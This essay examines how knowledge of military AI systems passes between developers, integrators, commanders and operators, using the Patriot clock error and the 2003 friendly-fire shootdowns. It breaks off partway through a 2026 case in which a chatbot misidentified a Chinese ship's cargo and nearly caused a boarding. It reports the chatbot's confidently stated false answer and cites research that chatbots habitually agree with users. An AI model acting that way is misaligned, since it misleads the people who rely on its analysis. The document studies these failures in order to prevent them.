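# How knowledge of military AI systems passes between developers, commanders and the public, and where it fails

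## The people who must understand a military AI system and how they inform one another

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find vehicles in drone footage, translate intercepted radio traffic, rank possible targets, guide missiles and search their own regulations. Hardly any of these systems stays with one organisation from development to use. A company builds the software, another company or a government office fits it into existing equipment, and soldiers who have met neither use it. Each group knows part of what the system does and has to learn the rest from the others, through documents, training, contracts and conversation. What each group knew became a public question in 2026, after US forces that were using AI to help choose targets destroyed a school at Minab, in Iran.

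### Who knows what

The developer is the organisation that builds or trains the software. It knows first-hand which data went into training, what goal its engineers set and how the software scored in the company's own trials. But most current systems use machine learning, which fits a mathematical function to a large set of examples, and Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, point out that no theory lets the developer predict how accurate the result will be. Developers measure accuracy on examples they held back from training, then assume that later inputs will resemble those examples. Only the people who go to the battlefield can tell them whether that assumption holds there.

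The integrator is the company or office that builds a developer's model into a larger military system. Integrators know which sensors feed the model, what the screen displays and which settings a user can change, but they rely on the developer for nearly everything they know about the model's internals. CETaS (2024), a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, warns that outsourcing reduces the government's direct oversight of design and development. The British government's page on the centre's method, *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, lists another weakness, which is that suppliers may not want to share all relevant information with their customer.

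Testers run the trials, known as test and evaluation, that show an armed force what a system does before and after it enters service. They know how the system behaved in those trials, but they rely on the developer to tell them what the training data covered and on commanders to tell them which conditions are worth testing. *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security*, the trade association techUK's summary of a Turing Institute study, reports that unequal access to information limits the supply of independent checks on defence AI, and that barriers to sharing information limit demand for them.

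The commander decides how to use a system and answers for the result. Commanders know the mission, the ground and how much risk is tolerable, but they learn almost everything about the software from others. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) suggests they ask how well the developer has defined the system's purpose, whether the training data supports its conclusions, and how the people using it understand what it displays. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, notes that published Australian doctrine does not yet state what standard a commander will be held to when AI wrote the strike recommendation.

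Operators use the system or read its output directly. They see current output, often alongside other evidence about the same place, so they have the best chance of noticing an error in time to act on it. They cannot see the training data or the errors that other units encountered earlier. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.

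Outside observers are the legislators, journalists, investigators, other states and members of the public who have no access to the system. They can observe its effects first-hand, such as a damaged building, but otherwise depend on what governments and companies release. Scholars are in the same position. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military systems, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) had to extrapolate where secrecy was heavy. They also complain that journalists often repeat the marketing of Palantir, an American maker of military software, without further scrutiny.

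### The party in the middle

Integrators get the least attention of any of these groups. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) argue in *Integrators at war* that research and public debate concentrate on the people who build AI and the people who use it, and overlook those who connect the two. One of their examples is the published summary of NATO's AI strategy, which refers throughout to developing and using AI but mentions integration only in relation to interoperability. Integrators' work goes unnoticed when they do it well, and after a failure people tend to blame a design fault or a user error without considering integration.

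The paper describes integrators as being in a "sandwich position" between developers and users. Developers have technical training but often little experience of politics or military work. Users are politicians, senior officers and their advisers, mostly trained in the humanities, social sciences or law. Integrators have to translate between the two groups, usually without the rank to insist on anything. A minister or general can overrule an integrator, or dismiss one who works as an outside consultant, so integrators may keep a problem to themselves.

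In a table attached to the preprint of their paper, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) rate each group on ten matters, from the first decision to adopt a system to the plan for an emergency. Developers get the lowest grade on five, among them understanding the system's overall purpose and its politics. Users get it on three: understanding the outputs, using them properly, and understanding what problem the software is solving. The two groups never get the lowest grade on the same matter, so in principle each could supply what the other lacks if someone passed the knowledge between them. The grades are based on the researchers' experience as advisers and teachers, not on a survey. Integrators get the lowest grade only on emergency planning, a better rating than the paper's conclusion suggests, since the researchers concede there that universities scarcely teach integration and that engineers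 hired for it probably lack the knowledge it requires.

As a case with no integrator, Müller and colleagues describe how American officials discussed a coming operation in Yemen on Signal, a public messaging app, and accidentally admitted a journalist to the group. The error came from a wrong number that one official's phone had stored after an automatic contact suggestion, not from broken encryption. Müller and colleagues are certain that trained integrators would have caught the problem. That is hard to know, and their own account of rank gives a reason to doubt it, since officials who preferred a consumer app might have ignored an integrator too. Their subject is also the decision to go to war, where users are few and very powerful. Within a war there are many more operators and trials are easier to arrange, but someone still has to mediate between the company and the unit.

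### What passes between them

Developers pass descriptions of a system's behaviour through integrators and testers to commanders and operators, much of it in writing. A model card is a short document stating a model's purpose, training data, test results and known limits. A system card is a longer version that covers a whole AI product, including its risks and safety tests. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Unlike the cards, which report findings, it also sets out the reasoning from findings to conclusion, so that a sceptical reader can challenge it. CETaS offers British security bodies a system card template with headings for legal matters, supply chain, performance, security and ethics, and pairs it with contract clauses that oblige suppliers to share information. Without these clauses, a buyer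 may lack the information to fill in much of the template.

The integrator sometimes starts with less documentation. Müller and colleagues imagine a government adapting an off-the-shelf large language model, an AI model that is trained on text and answers requests in ordinary language. Leading developers publish system cards for such models, so Müller and colleagues exaggerate when they say that the models come with practically no documentation. But an integrator cannot learn from a card written for general customers how the model handles a military staff's questions, and the card may go out of date when the developer updates the model underneath the finished system.

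A correct figure can also be misunderstood when it passes from developer to operator. Stadelmann and colleagues describe software that inspects large items by examining up to 30 separate image patches of each. If the software is right on 95 per cent of patches and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error on an item with 30 patches is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 per cent. The developer could then correctly report 95 per cent accuracy while the operator correctly reports mistakes on nearly four items in five.

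Intent passes the other way, from the commander to the system. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired result, which guides those who carry it out. Human subordinates fill its gaps from training and common sense, but software needs settings, such as an area to search, a type of object, or a score above which to raise an alert. Somebody has to turn the statement into settings, and whatever fits no setting gets left out. Users may prefer this. Müller and colleagues describe a 2003 American experiment with planning software in which users kept asking for one simple way to enter a statement and avoided the richer, more complicated method. When the question is whether to go to war, Müller and colleagues think users often cannot specify what they want from the software beyond good advice. The developer will still have given the software a definite goal.

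Finally, experience of use should flow back to the developer and out to the public. This matters more for software than for a human subordinate because most deployed models do not learn on the job. As Stadelmann and colleagues explain, the developer fixes the model's parameters before release. If an operator notices a mistake and tells nobody, the model will make it again, for that operator and for every other unit that has the model. Probasco and colleagues therefore want units to log how they use these systems and how well they work, and to appoint an AI safety officer who reports incidents to developers and other users. They also want some reports published, so that other armed forces and civilian users can avoid the same harm and a rival state is less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack. Probasco and colleagues admit, however, that officers are inclined by habit to keep such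 reports in official channels.

### When two parties share an understanding

Two parties share an understanding of a system when they predict the same behaviour from it in the same stated conditions. People can read the same document and attend the same briefing without reaching that agreement. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022) similarly defines trust by a person's expectations of how the AI will perform, with no assumption about motives. These expectations can be written down before a trial. The UK MoD directive *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* ties dependability to a context made up of the mission or task, the human involvement, the environment and the constraints of the system. Predictions that leave out these conditions are hard to compare.

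In an invented example, a company trains a detector to mark trucks in drone images and tests it on 1,000 pictures, each showing one truck on a cloudless day. The detector finds 950, and the company prints "95 per cent detection" on the data sheet. An army unit takes the detector to a valley with frequent morning fog. The company's engineer and the unit's operator are then asked separately how many of 100 trucks the detector will find. For a clear afternoon, both answer 95. For a foggy morning, the operator still answers 95, because the data sheet contains nothing about weather, but the engineer answers "no idea, we never tried it". The two share an understanding of how the detector performs in clear weather, but not of how it performs in fog.

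Stadelmann and colleagues stress that a model of this type still produces an answer when the input is unlike anything in its training. It may also give no sign that the input is unusual. On the screen, an empty valley would look the same as one full of trucks the model had missed, both to the operator and to the commander about to send a convoy through. If the data sheet had included the line "clear weather only; no results for fog, rain, snow or darkness", the operator would have given the same answer as the engineer.

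Two people can agree about a system and both be wrong. If the engineer had also guessed 95 for fog, the two would have shared an understanding, but a trial in which the detector found 40 trucks would have shown that both were mistaken. The parties' predictions therefore need to be compared with each other and with the result. Probasco and colleagues give a real example of a similar detector, a model that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead pictures of Houston and would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. They ask for trials under varied conditions, and for someone to tell users where the system performed badly.

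### Four kinds of system

People need to predict different things about different kinds of system, and the phrase "military AI" hides this. Wood and colleagues would drop the word "AI" from debates about these systems as far as possible, because a criticism of one kind often does not apply to another.

In weapon automation, software selects or attacks a target without a person's input at that moment. The worries, in their account, are mostly about reliability, predictability and mistaken targets. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile carries an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Played as film, those frames would last only 3.7 to 9.25 hours, depending on the frame rate. The comparison is rough, since engineers presumably picked the frames with care, but it shows how little an outsider can predict from a published frame count. In the same account, autonomous weapons are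 less likely than advisory software to tempt people into handing over their judgement. That holds best where no crew supervises the weapon, because a crew with the power to stop a launch can also defer to the machine.

Facial recognition and speech analysis software can fail in different ways. Clearview AI, an American company, offered Ukraine a facial recognition system built on billions of pictures from the internet. The obvious dangers are that it could produce false matches or be less accurate for some ethnic groups than for others. Another company, Primer, sells software for analysing Russian radio speech, which could flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. A commander could not use good results on faces to judge how well the speech software handles dialects.

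A decision-support system gathers information and suggests options but leaves the decision to a person. Its effect therefore depends on how that person interprets its output, so automation bias is a central concern. Wood and colleagues note that a system for sorting intelligence and a system for nominating targets can make the same mistake equally often. The targeting system's mistake is worse because it is closer to a strike.

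Language models can hallucinate, meaning that they present false statements as fact. The danger depends partly on how the model is used. GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon tool, uses a language model mainly to find relevant passages in the department's many policy documents, and Wood and colleagues see few dangers in it because it writes little text. They are much more critical of iFinder, a German product whose maker says that its chatbot cannot hallucinate because it works from the customer's validated documents. They reply that sound documents may improve the answers, but the model still generates the most probable text, which can depart from the documents.

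Unfamiliar input can cause trouble for any system that relies on machine learning, whether it steers a missile or drafts a memo. Some products also combine several kinds of AI. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines image recognition with software that reads text, sends alerts when conditions set by the user are met, and answers questions in plain English. An officer who asks it about a bridge and reads that four launchers are nearby has to know whether image-recognition software counted them in a satellite picture or a language model took the number from a social media post. The officer can learn this from the statement's provenance, the record of where the information came from and what processed it, but only if somebody kept that record and the officer can see it.

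## Patriot missiles, 1991 and 2003: faults that were known but not explained to crews

In the invented case of the truck detector, a data sheet that left out the weather led an operator to trust software in fog. The US Army had a similar, real case in 1991 with Patriot, a mobile air defence system much older than today's machine learning. Patriot finds objects by radar, sorts them by computer into aircraft and several kinds of missile, and launches its own missiles at hostile ones. Engineers wrote the sorting rules themselves instead of fitting them to examples, but Patriot was still among the first American battlefield weapons able to apply lethal force with little direct human oversight, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on the system in the late 1970s.

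A Patriot battery has a radar, eight launchers and a truck-mounted control station where the operators sit. A battalion usually has six batteries and a command post. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks automatic mode suited that job. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly. When the Army fielded it in January 1984, the guidance for crews was not to use automatic mode. But a ballistic missile arrives too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, so in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic against Iraq's Scud missiles.

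The American company Raytheon developed the Patriot system. The Army's Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, maintained the software and sent new versions to the crews, so its role was roughly that of the integrator.

### A clock that fell behind

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks near Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. It wounded another 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. Alpha Battery, which was guarding the Dhahran air base, did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), explains why.

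When Patriot's radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the software uses the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. The radar then processes only the signals from a limited region around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the system confirms it as a Scud and can engage it, but the system loses the Scud if the gate is in the wrong place.

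Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from when the crew switched the computer on, and stored the count as a whole number. To convert the count to seconds, the software multiplied it by 0.1. Computers hold numbers in binary, where the digits of 0.1 run 0.000110011001100 and so on without end, as those of one third do in decimal. Patriot's registers, the computer's temporary stores for numbers, held 24 bits, so the computer cut off the remaining digits. Keeping 23 binary places gives 0.0999999046, which is about 0.000000095 too small.

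The error is therefore about a ten-millionth of a second per tick, and it accumulates. A hundred hours contain 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3.6 million ticks, and 3.6 million times the shortfall comes to 0.343 seconds. The same sum reproduces every clock error that GAO lists:

| Hours since restart | Clock ticks | Clock error (seconds) | Approximate shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 | 0.0034 | 7 |
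| 8 | 288,000 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 720,000 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 1,728,000 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 2,592,000 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 | 687 |

A third of a second matters because a Scud is so fast. The distances in the table are rough, since they imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, somewhat more than the 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,700 metres per second) that GAO gives elsewhere. Project Office officials told GAO that the system would not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent or more. Israeli crews had measured a 20 per cent shift after 8 hours. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, it reaches 50 per cent after about 20 hours, and Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100. The 20-hour limit does not depend on the speed implied by the table.

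The remedy was to switch the computer off and on again. That took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero.

### Fifteen days of messages

The Army had designed Patriot to fight Soviet aircraft in Europe, where batteries would move often and run for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf, it placed them in fixed positions to guard bases and cities and left them running. Nobody had used Patriot against Scuds before, so the Project Office needed information from the field. The system had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders decided against using portable ones because they feared these might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and the evidence of the clock error came from Israel.

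The Israeli data reached the Project Office on 11 February. Army officials believed the Israeli experience was unusual because they assumed other crews did not run their systems for 8 hours or more at a time. But they confirmed some loss of accuracy, wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. They did not use the data to work out how long the system could run before it stopped tracking Scuds.

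On 21 February the office warned Patriot users in a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and offset the target, and told them that improved software was on its way. The message did not specify how many hours were too long. Officials later said they had seen no need for more detail because they presumed no crew would run a battery long enough to lose a target.

The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Officials blamed the time needed to arrange wartime air and ground transport. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot missile's tragic failure might have been averted* (1991), the software tape was in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, but nobody installed it in Alpha Battery's computer until after the attack. The two dates could both be right if the tape was in transit within the country between them.

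Counting back 100 hours from the attack, Alpha Battery must have been running since 21 February at the latest, the day of the message. By the 20-hour limit, it lost the ability to track a Scud no later than 22 February and remained in that state for more than three days. A useful message would have read something like this:

> Patriot loses accuracy against Scuds the longer it runs without a restart. After 8 hours the range gate is off by a fifth. After about 20 hours the system will not track a Scud or fire at one. Restart the computer every 4 hours and write down the time. A restart takes 60 to 90 seconds, so agree times with neighbouring batteries to avoid all restarting at once. Report any battery that has run for more than 8 hours without a restart. Follow these steps until you have installed the corrected software.

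On 11 February, the office could have worked out the 20-hour limit with one line of arithmetic. The request for reports would have helped the office as well as the crews, because one reply from a battery that had been on for two days would have shown that the office's belief about running times was wrong.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing* (2024), blames a disconnect between Army users and software contractors. He writes that the specialists did not prioritize the upgrade because they thought such long runs were unlikely. GAO's dates support his point about that assumption, but they give less support to his claim about priority, since the programmers finished the upgrade in only five days. A crew that knew the limit could have kept its battery working without waiting for the upgrade.

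GAO established that the clock error kept Alpha Battery from engaging the Scud, but not whether its missiles would have destroyed it. Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a committee of Congress in 1992 that optical evidence pointed to a high miss rate throughout the war. Hawley lists that testimony among the sources on the controversy but declines to discuss how well Patriot did against Scuds. *Patriots hold your applause* (2003) quotes Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, who called the Scuds "vexingly difficult" for Patriot to intercept. One reason may be that they tended to break up in flight. Nobody can therefore say how many of the 28 soldiers a restart would have saved.

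### The Tornado

When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, Patriot's job was again to stop ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defence against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing its pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the causes found by the RAF's board of inquiry.

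Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other signs. One such sign was failure to answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal to which friendly aircraft send a coded reply. The programmed criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they had to cover the many types available worldwide. The Tornado had just begun its descent, and its flight profile met these criteria. The operators saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, challenged it and got no answer. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

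The Tornado did not answer because its IFF had failed, most likely because of a power loss that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked that the encrypted code, Mode 4, worked before engine start. The battery could challenge on Mode 4 but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and its operators had little chance of learning from anyone else that a friendly aircraft was coming in.

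The board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at under ten seconds. The board found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and gave little attention to those specific to Iraq or to recognising false alarms. The board called the crew fully trained but listed their training as a contributory cause.

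### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Some units left the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, a track appeared that looked like an Iraqi ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer running the engagement from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley is sure that the officer only wanted to prepare. But because the batteries were in automatic mode, a launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. The tactical director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The launchers fired, and the missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier.

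Accounts differ on what the operators saw. Central Command, the US military headquarters responsible for the Middle East, found that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference created a false missile track. In his account, the interceptor switched on its own seeker as it neared the predicted point, looked for a missile and found the F/A-18. *Machine Failing* describes a mechanism that could reconcile the two accounts. When Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile paths, or "ghost tracks".

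*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports, citing unnamed sources, that several batteries appeared to be tracking the missile and that its predicted point of impact was the firing battery itself. The batteries' radars may have produced this track between them. If so, their agreement was poor evidence that the missile was real, though a crew would naturally take it as confirmation.

Robert Riggs, a television reporter who had travelled with that battalion before the shootdown, also describes a battery about 100 miles further south. It was ordered to launch at White's lead aircraft, whose symbol had also changed to that of a missile. Because the battery was further back, its officers had time to look at the flight data, and they held fire. The battery that fired had a screen tab that would have shown whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but its missiles launched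 before anyone could check. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### What people knew beforehand

Patriot's operational tests had shown that its automatic logic could misclassify what it tracked. Hawley reports that upgrades did not fully correct this and that operator training, tactics and standing procedures never included information about it. *Machine Failing* quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre on the error that killed the Tornado's crew. He says testers had identified the risk that Patriot would mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected it and operators did not learn of it in training.

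Problems with friend-or-foe identification were also long-standing. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, says in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that joint tests had found communication problems in telling friend from foe as far back as the early 1990s. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, found that the Mode 4 identification system had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The panel was "puzzled" that nobody had shown enough resolve to fix it.

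False missile tracks also appeared in the weeks before the invasion. According to an internal Army report quoted by Riggs, a battery in Jordan had seen them, but its experience did not reach the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Sharing it could have minimised the problem, according to the report. Crews in Kuwait then discovered the false tracks for themselves. Riggs was in a battalion operations centre when a Raytheon employee burst in shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told him they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. One officer was writing daily reports on the false tracks for higher command. The battalion commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative, but the company's trainer could not make the equipment reproduce the tracks for practice.

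Ding treats the ghost tracks as relatively hard to predict, which seems fair for the engineers who designed the system. But by April 2003, crews had seen many false tracks and still lacked an explanation and a way to practise. Pilots had even less information. White's father said the only warning his son and the other pilots received was the news that Patriot had shot down the Tornado.

Investigators could not fully reconstruct the second shootdown, because none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working. Soldiers had complained to Riggs's team that the recorders often broke and that spares were scarce. In 1991, American commanders had recorders available but chose not to use them. In both wars, the Army sent crews to fight with a system it was still learning about and lost much of the evidence.

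### Why neither the software nor the training changed

Part of the problem with the software was how the Pentagon bought it. Ding describes a "waterfall" process in which the Army sets its requirements first, the contractor designs and builds the system, and soldiers try it near the end, when basic changes are slow and expensive. In 1985 Raytheon won a contract to modernise Patriot's software, and Ding traces the failures of 2003 to choices made from that time on. Hawley adds that Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 made the Army complacent, and the people who used the system stopped pressing developers about classification errors. Developers kept looking for technical fixes, including more artificial intelligence.

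Training failed to change for a more bureaucratic reason. If a test finds a fault in equipment, the Army's independent evaluator can require the programme manager to produce a "get well" plan and can monitor its progress. If the fault is in training, the evaluator can only inform the commands in charge of schools and units, which need not even acknowledge the message. Hawley observed this during a 2006 test of new Patriot software, after the shootdowns, but his review of earlier reports found much the same. Evaluators had set human errors aside as isolated training problems for someone to fix later, and usually nobody fixed them.

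Testers also assumed, without testing it, that operators would make up for the known classification errors. Hawley argues that the reliability of the whole system depends on the crew as well as the software, so when engineers leave a fault for operators to catch, trials should measure how often they catch it.

The Army's training made that less likely. Its board of inquiry criticised an emphasis on "rote drills" over judgement. Crews practised set routines, passed evaluations based on those routines and took this as proof that they were ready for combat. The Army placed inexperienced people in key positions and, after 1991, reduced operators' training. Hawley had warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper on automation in air defence. Twelve years later he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry, and one of the inquiry's technical specialists told him it had predicted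 everything that happened to Patriot in the war. Most of the paper summarised research that was already public.

Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, because the faulty identification left them so little time. The battery that held its fire is evidence against this view, as is the British finding that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado. But the account of that battery depends on Riggs's unnamed sources, and the battery had more time than the one that fired. Hawley himself has become less hopeful about training. He writes that people are very poor at watching an automatic system for hours and then stepping in correctly within seconds, and that he is no longer sure what adequate training for that job would be.

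### A missing number and a missing lesson

The clock error grew at the same rate in every battery, so an instruction to restart the computer after a set number of hours would have prevented the failure at Dhahran. The operators already knew how to restart it. The Project Office's message, which reached users four days before the attack, identified the fault but did not include how long a battery could run safely or what crews should do.

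In 2003 the crews were not given even a vague warning about aircraft that looked like anti-radiation missiles, at least not in their training. A good notice would have told them that a friendly aircraft descending towards them could show up as a missile if its IFF was not working, and that they should check its speed and height before firing. It would have helped less than the 1991 notice, because whether a symbol was false depended on the aircraft, the radars nearby and the state of communications. Operators also had at most a minute to decide, and their drills had taught them to fire early, so they needed training that included false alarms.

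Still, crews could change their behavior very quickly once they knew of a fault. Riggs's sources say that the day after the F/A-18 was lost, the same battery's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had no contact with the command post and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft, so this was the right decision, but a crew that ignores every track would also let a real missile through. Better training would have taught the officers to tell aircraft from missiles.

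Each gap would have been exposed by a different record. In 1991, a log of the hours since each system's last restart would have shown the office in Huntsville that it was wrong about how crews used the system. Before 2003, the Army could have listed every misclassification found in tests, along with the software change and training exercise that addressed it. Blank entries would have shown commanders which errors they were leaving to their operators.

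### What the public heard, and what changed

The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) led with Patriot's interception of all nine Iraqi missiles it engaged. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of which (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft. Ding counts 12 engagements, three of which (25 per cent) were friendly-fire incidents, because he includes one in which an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft. All these figures can be correct, because the Army's measures how often Patriot stopped the missiles it engaged, which a general might want to know, while the other two measure how often engagements involved friendly fire, which a pilot flying past a battery would need to know.

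The Defense Science Board reported that allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during a campaign in which Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The panel estimated that the some 60 Patriot units deployed had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. Even if the software went wrong only once in a million such opportunities, a few mistakes would be likely. The Army was using the automatic mode, which suited heavy missile attacks, in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

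Outsiders learned much less about causes. The panel's full report and the reports of the Army's boards are classified. Central Command's public summary on the F/A-18 did not explain why the batteries had misidentified the jet, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, an internal Army paper from September 2003, had already acknowledged that training and problems working with other systems may have contributed. Press reports blamed the Tornado's crew for leaving their IFF off, an explanation the British board later ruled out.

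After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence, and they fired no more missiles in that campaign. The British board's reviewer called for every aircraft to test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and for a cockpit warning whenever the equipment failed. The Army added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes as a step back from full automation. When it is on, the system cannot fire until an operator consents to each engagement. Weapon Safe replaced the improvised use of standby, under which an order to get ready had worked as an order to fire.

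Training changed less. Crews now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the computer's classification, but courses are not much longer. Hawley's team demonstrated a programme of repeated, coached practice with hard cases. Units acquired the extra training equipment, but the new way of teaching received little follow-up. In the 2006 test, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still frequent, but the request to release the software mostly left out the human errors and training gaps that the test had revealed. The Pentagon's director of operational testing concluded from a later test that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017, Hawley reported that crews still made the same kinds of mistakes in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

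## The Chinese cargo ship, 2026: an AI answer passed on as an ordinary intelligence report

When US forces struck the school at Minab on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, they had missed a note identifying the target as a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. During the same war, a false claim about a Chinese ship reached commanders. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* on 18 September.

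That spring, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. CNN had four unnamed sources for this, and Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the passage attributing each claim. Two sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of those two and a third source said aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely. They called off the boarding after finding that an analyst at Special Operations Command had produced the report with the help of AI, and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

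Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells CNN's account of how the analyst worked. The analyst gave a chatbot intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and gave the wrong answer about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and circulated it.

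In this case, the analyst was the operator and the officers preparing the boarding were the commanders. The public does not know who the developer was or whether there was an integrator, because CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

### What went missing on the way

The chatbot drew on open sources, which might include a shipping website or a company brochure, and on intercepts, which might include half of a telephone call. An analyst who reads these one at a time can decide how far to trust each, but the chatbot merged them into one answer. Unless it attached a reference to every statement, the analyst could not tell whether the claim about nuclear components came from an intercept, a website or no source at all.

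The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the answer a hallucination. That may be right, but the published facts would also fit a model that matched a real manifest entry to the wrong substance or relied on a false web page. Anyone trying to prevent a repeat would need to know which happened, because removing unreliable websites from the chatbot's sources would address a false page but not a hallucination.

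The analyst did not notice that the answer was wrong. Language models write as fluently from weak evidence as from strong, so the wording does little to help a reader judge how uncertain a claim is. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, warns that models make false analysis sound persuasive, which makes analysts and commanders more likely to accept it. Defense One (2026) describes research at Wharton, an American business school, which found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results. They relied on the software's answers even when they knew the answers were wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study in the same article found that chatbots give users false confidence by habitually agreeing with them. These studies concern chatbot users in general. The answer that this analyst read is not public, and it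 may have included a caveat that the analyst left out.

At that point one person still knew that a chatbot had drawn the conclusion. The circulated report evidently did not make this clear, since officials discovered it only when they looked more closely. Using AI for the layout added another risk. The software only had to arrange an existing finding, but a model that rewrites text can also change its meaning. For example, a model asked for a crisp official sentence could easily turn the cautious "The cargo is consistent with centrifuge parts" into "the ship is carrying centrifuge parts". It is unknown whether this kind of change happened to the analyst's text.

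The commanders received a conclusion with no obvious way to trace it back to the manifest. They could have asked the author what it was based on, but the report gave them no particular reason to. Wide circulation may have made the problem worse, because several headquarters that have all read the same report can appear to agree independently. Something similar may have happened in 2003, when several Patriot batteries seemed to confirm a missile track that their own radars may have produced between them.

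Officials traced the claim back to the chatbot, so the analyst or some surviving record must have preserved the connection. It is not known what prompted them to look. They had more time than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, who had a minute at most, because a cargo ship is slow and a boarding takes time to prepare. An air strike on the same ship might have left less time to reconsider. Calling off the boarding did not remove the false report from every database that held it, so another analyst or chatbot might still find it and treat it as evidence.

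### Why the format was persuasive

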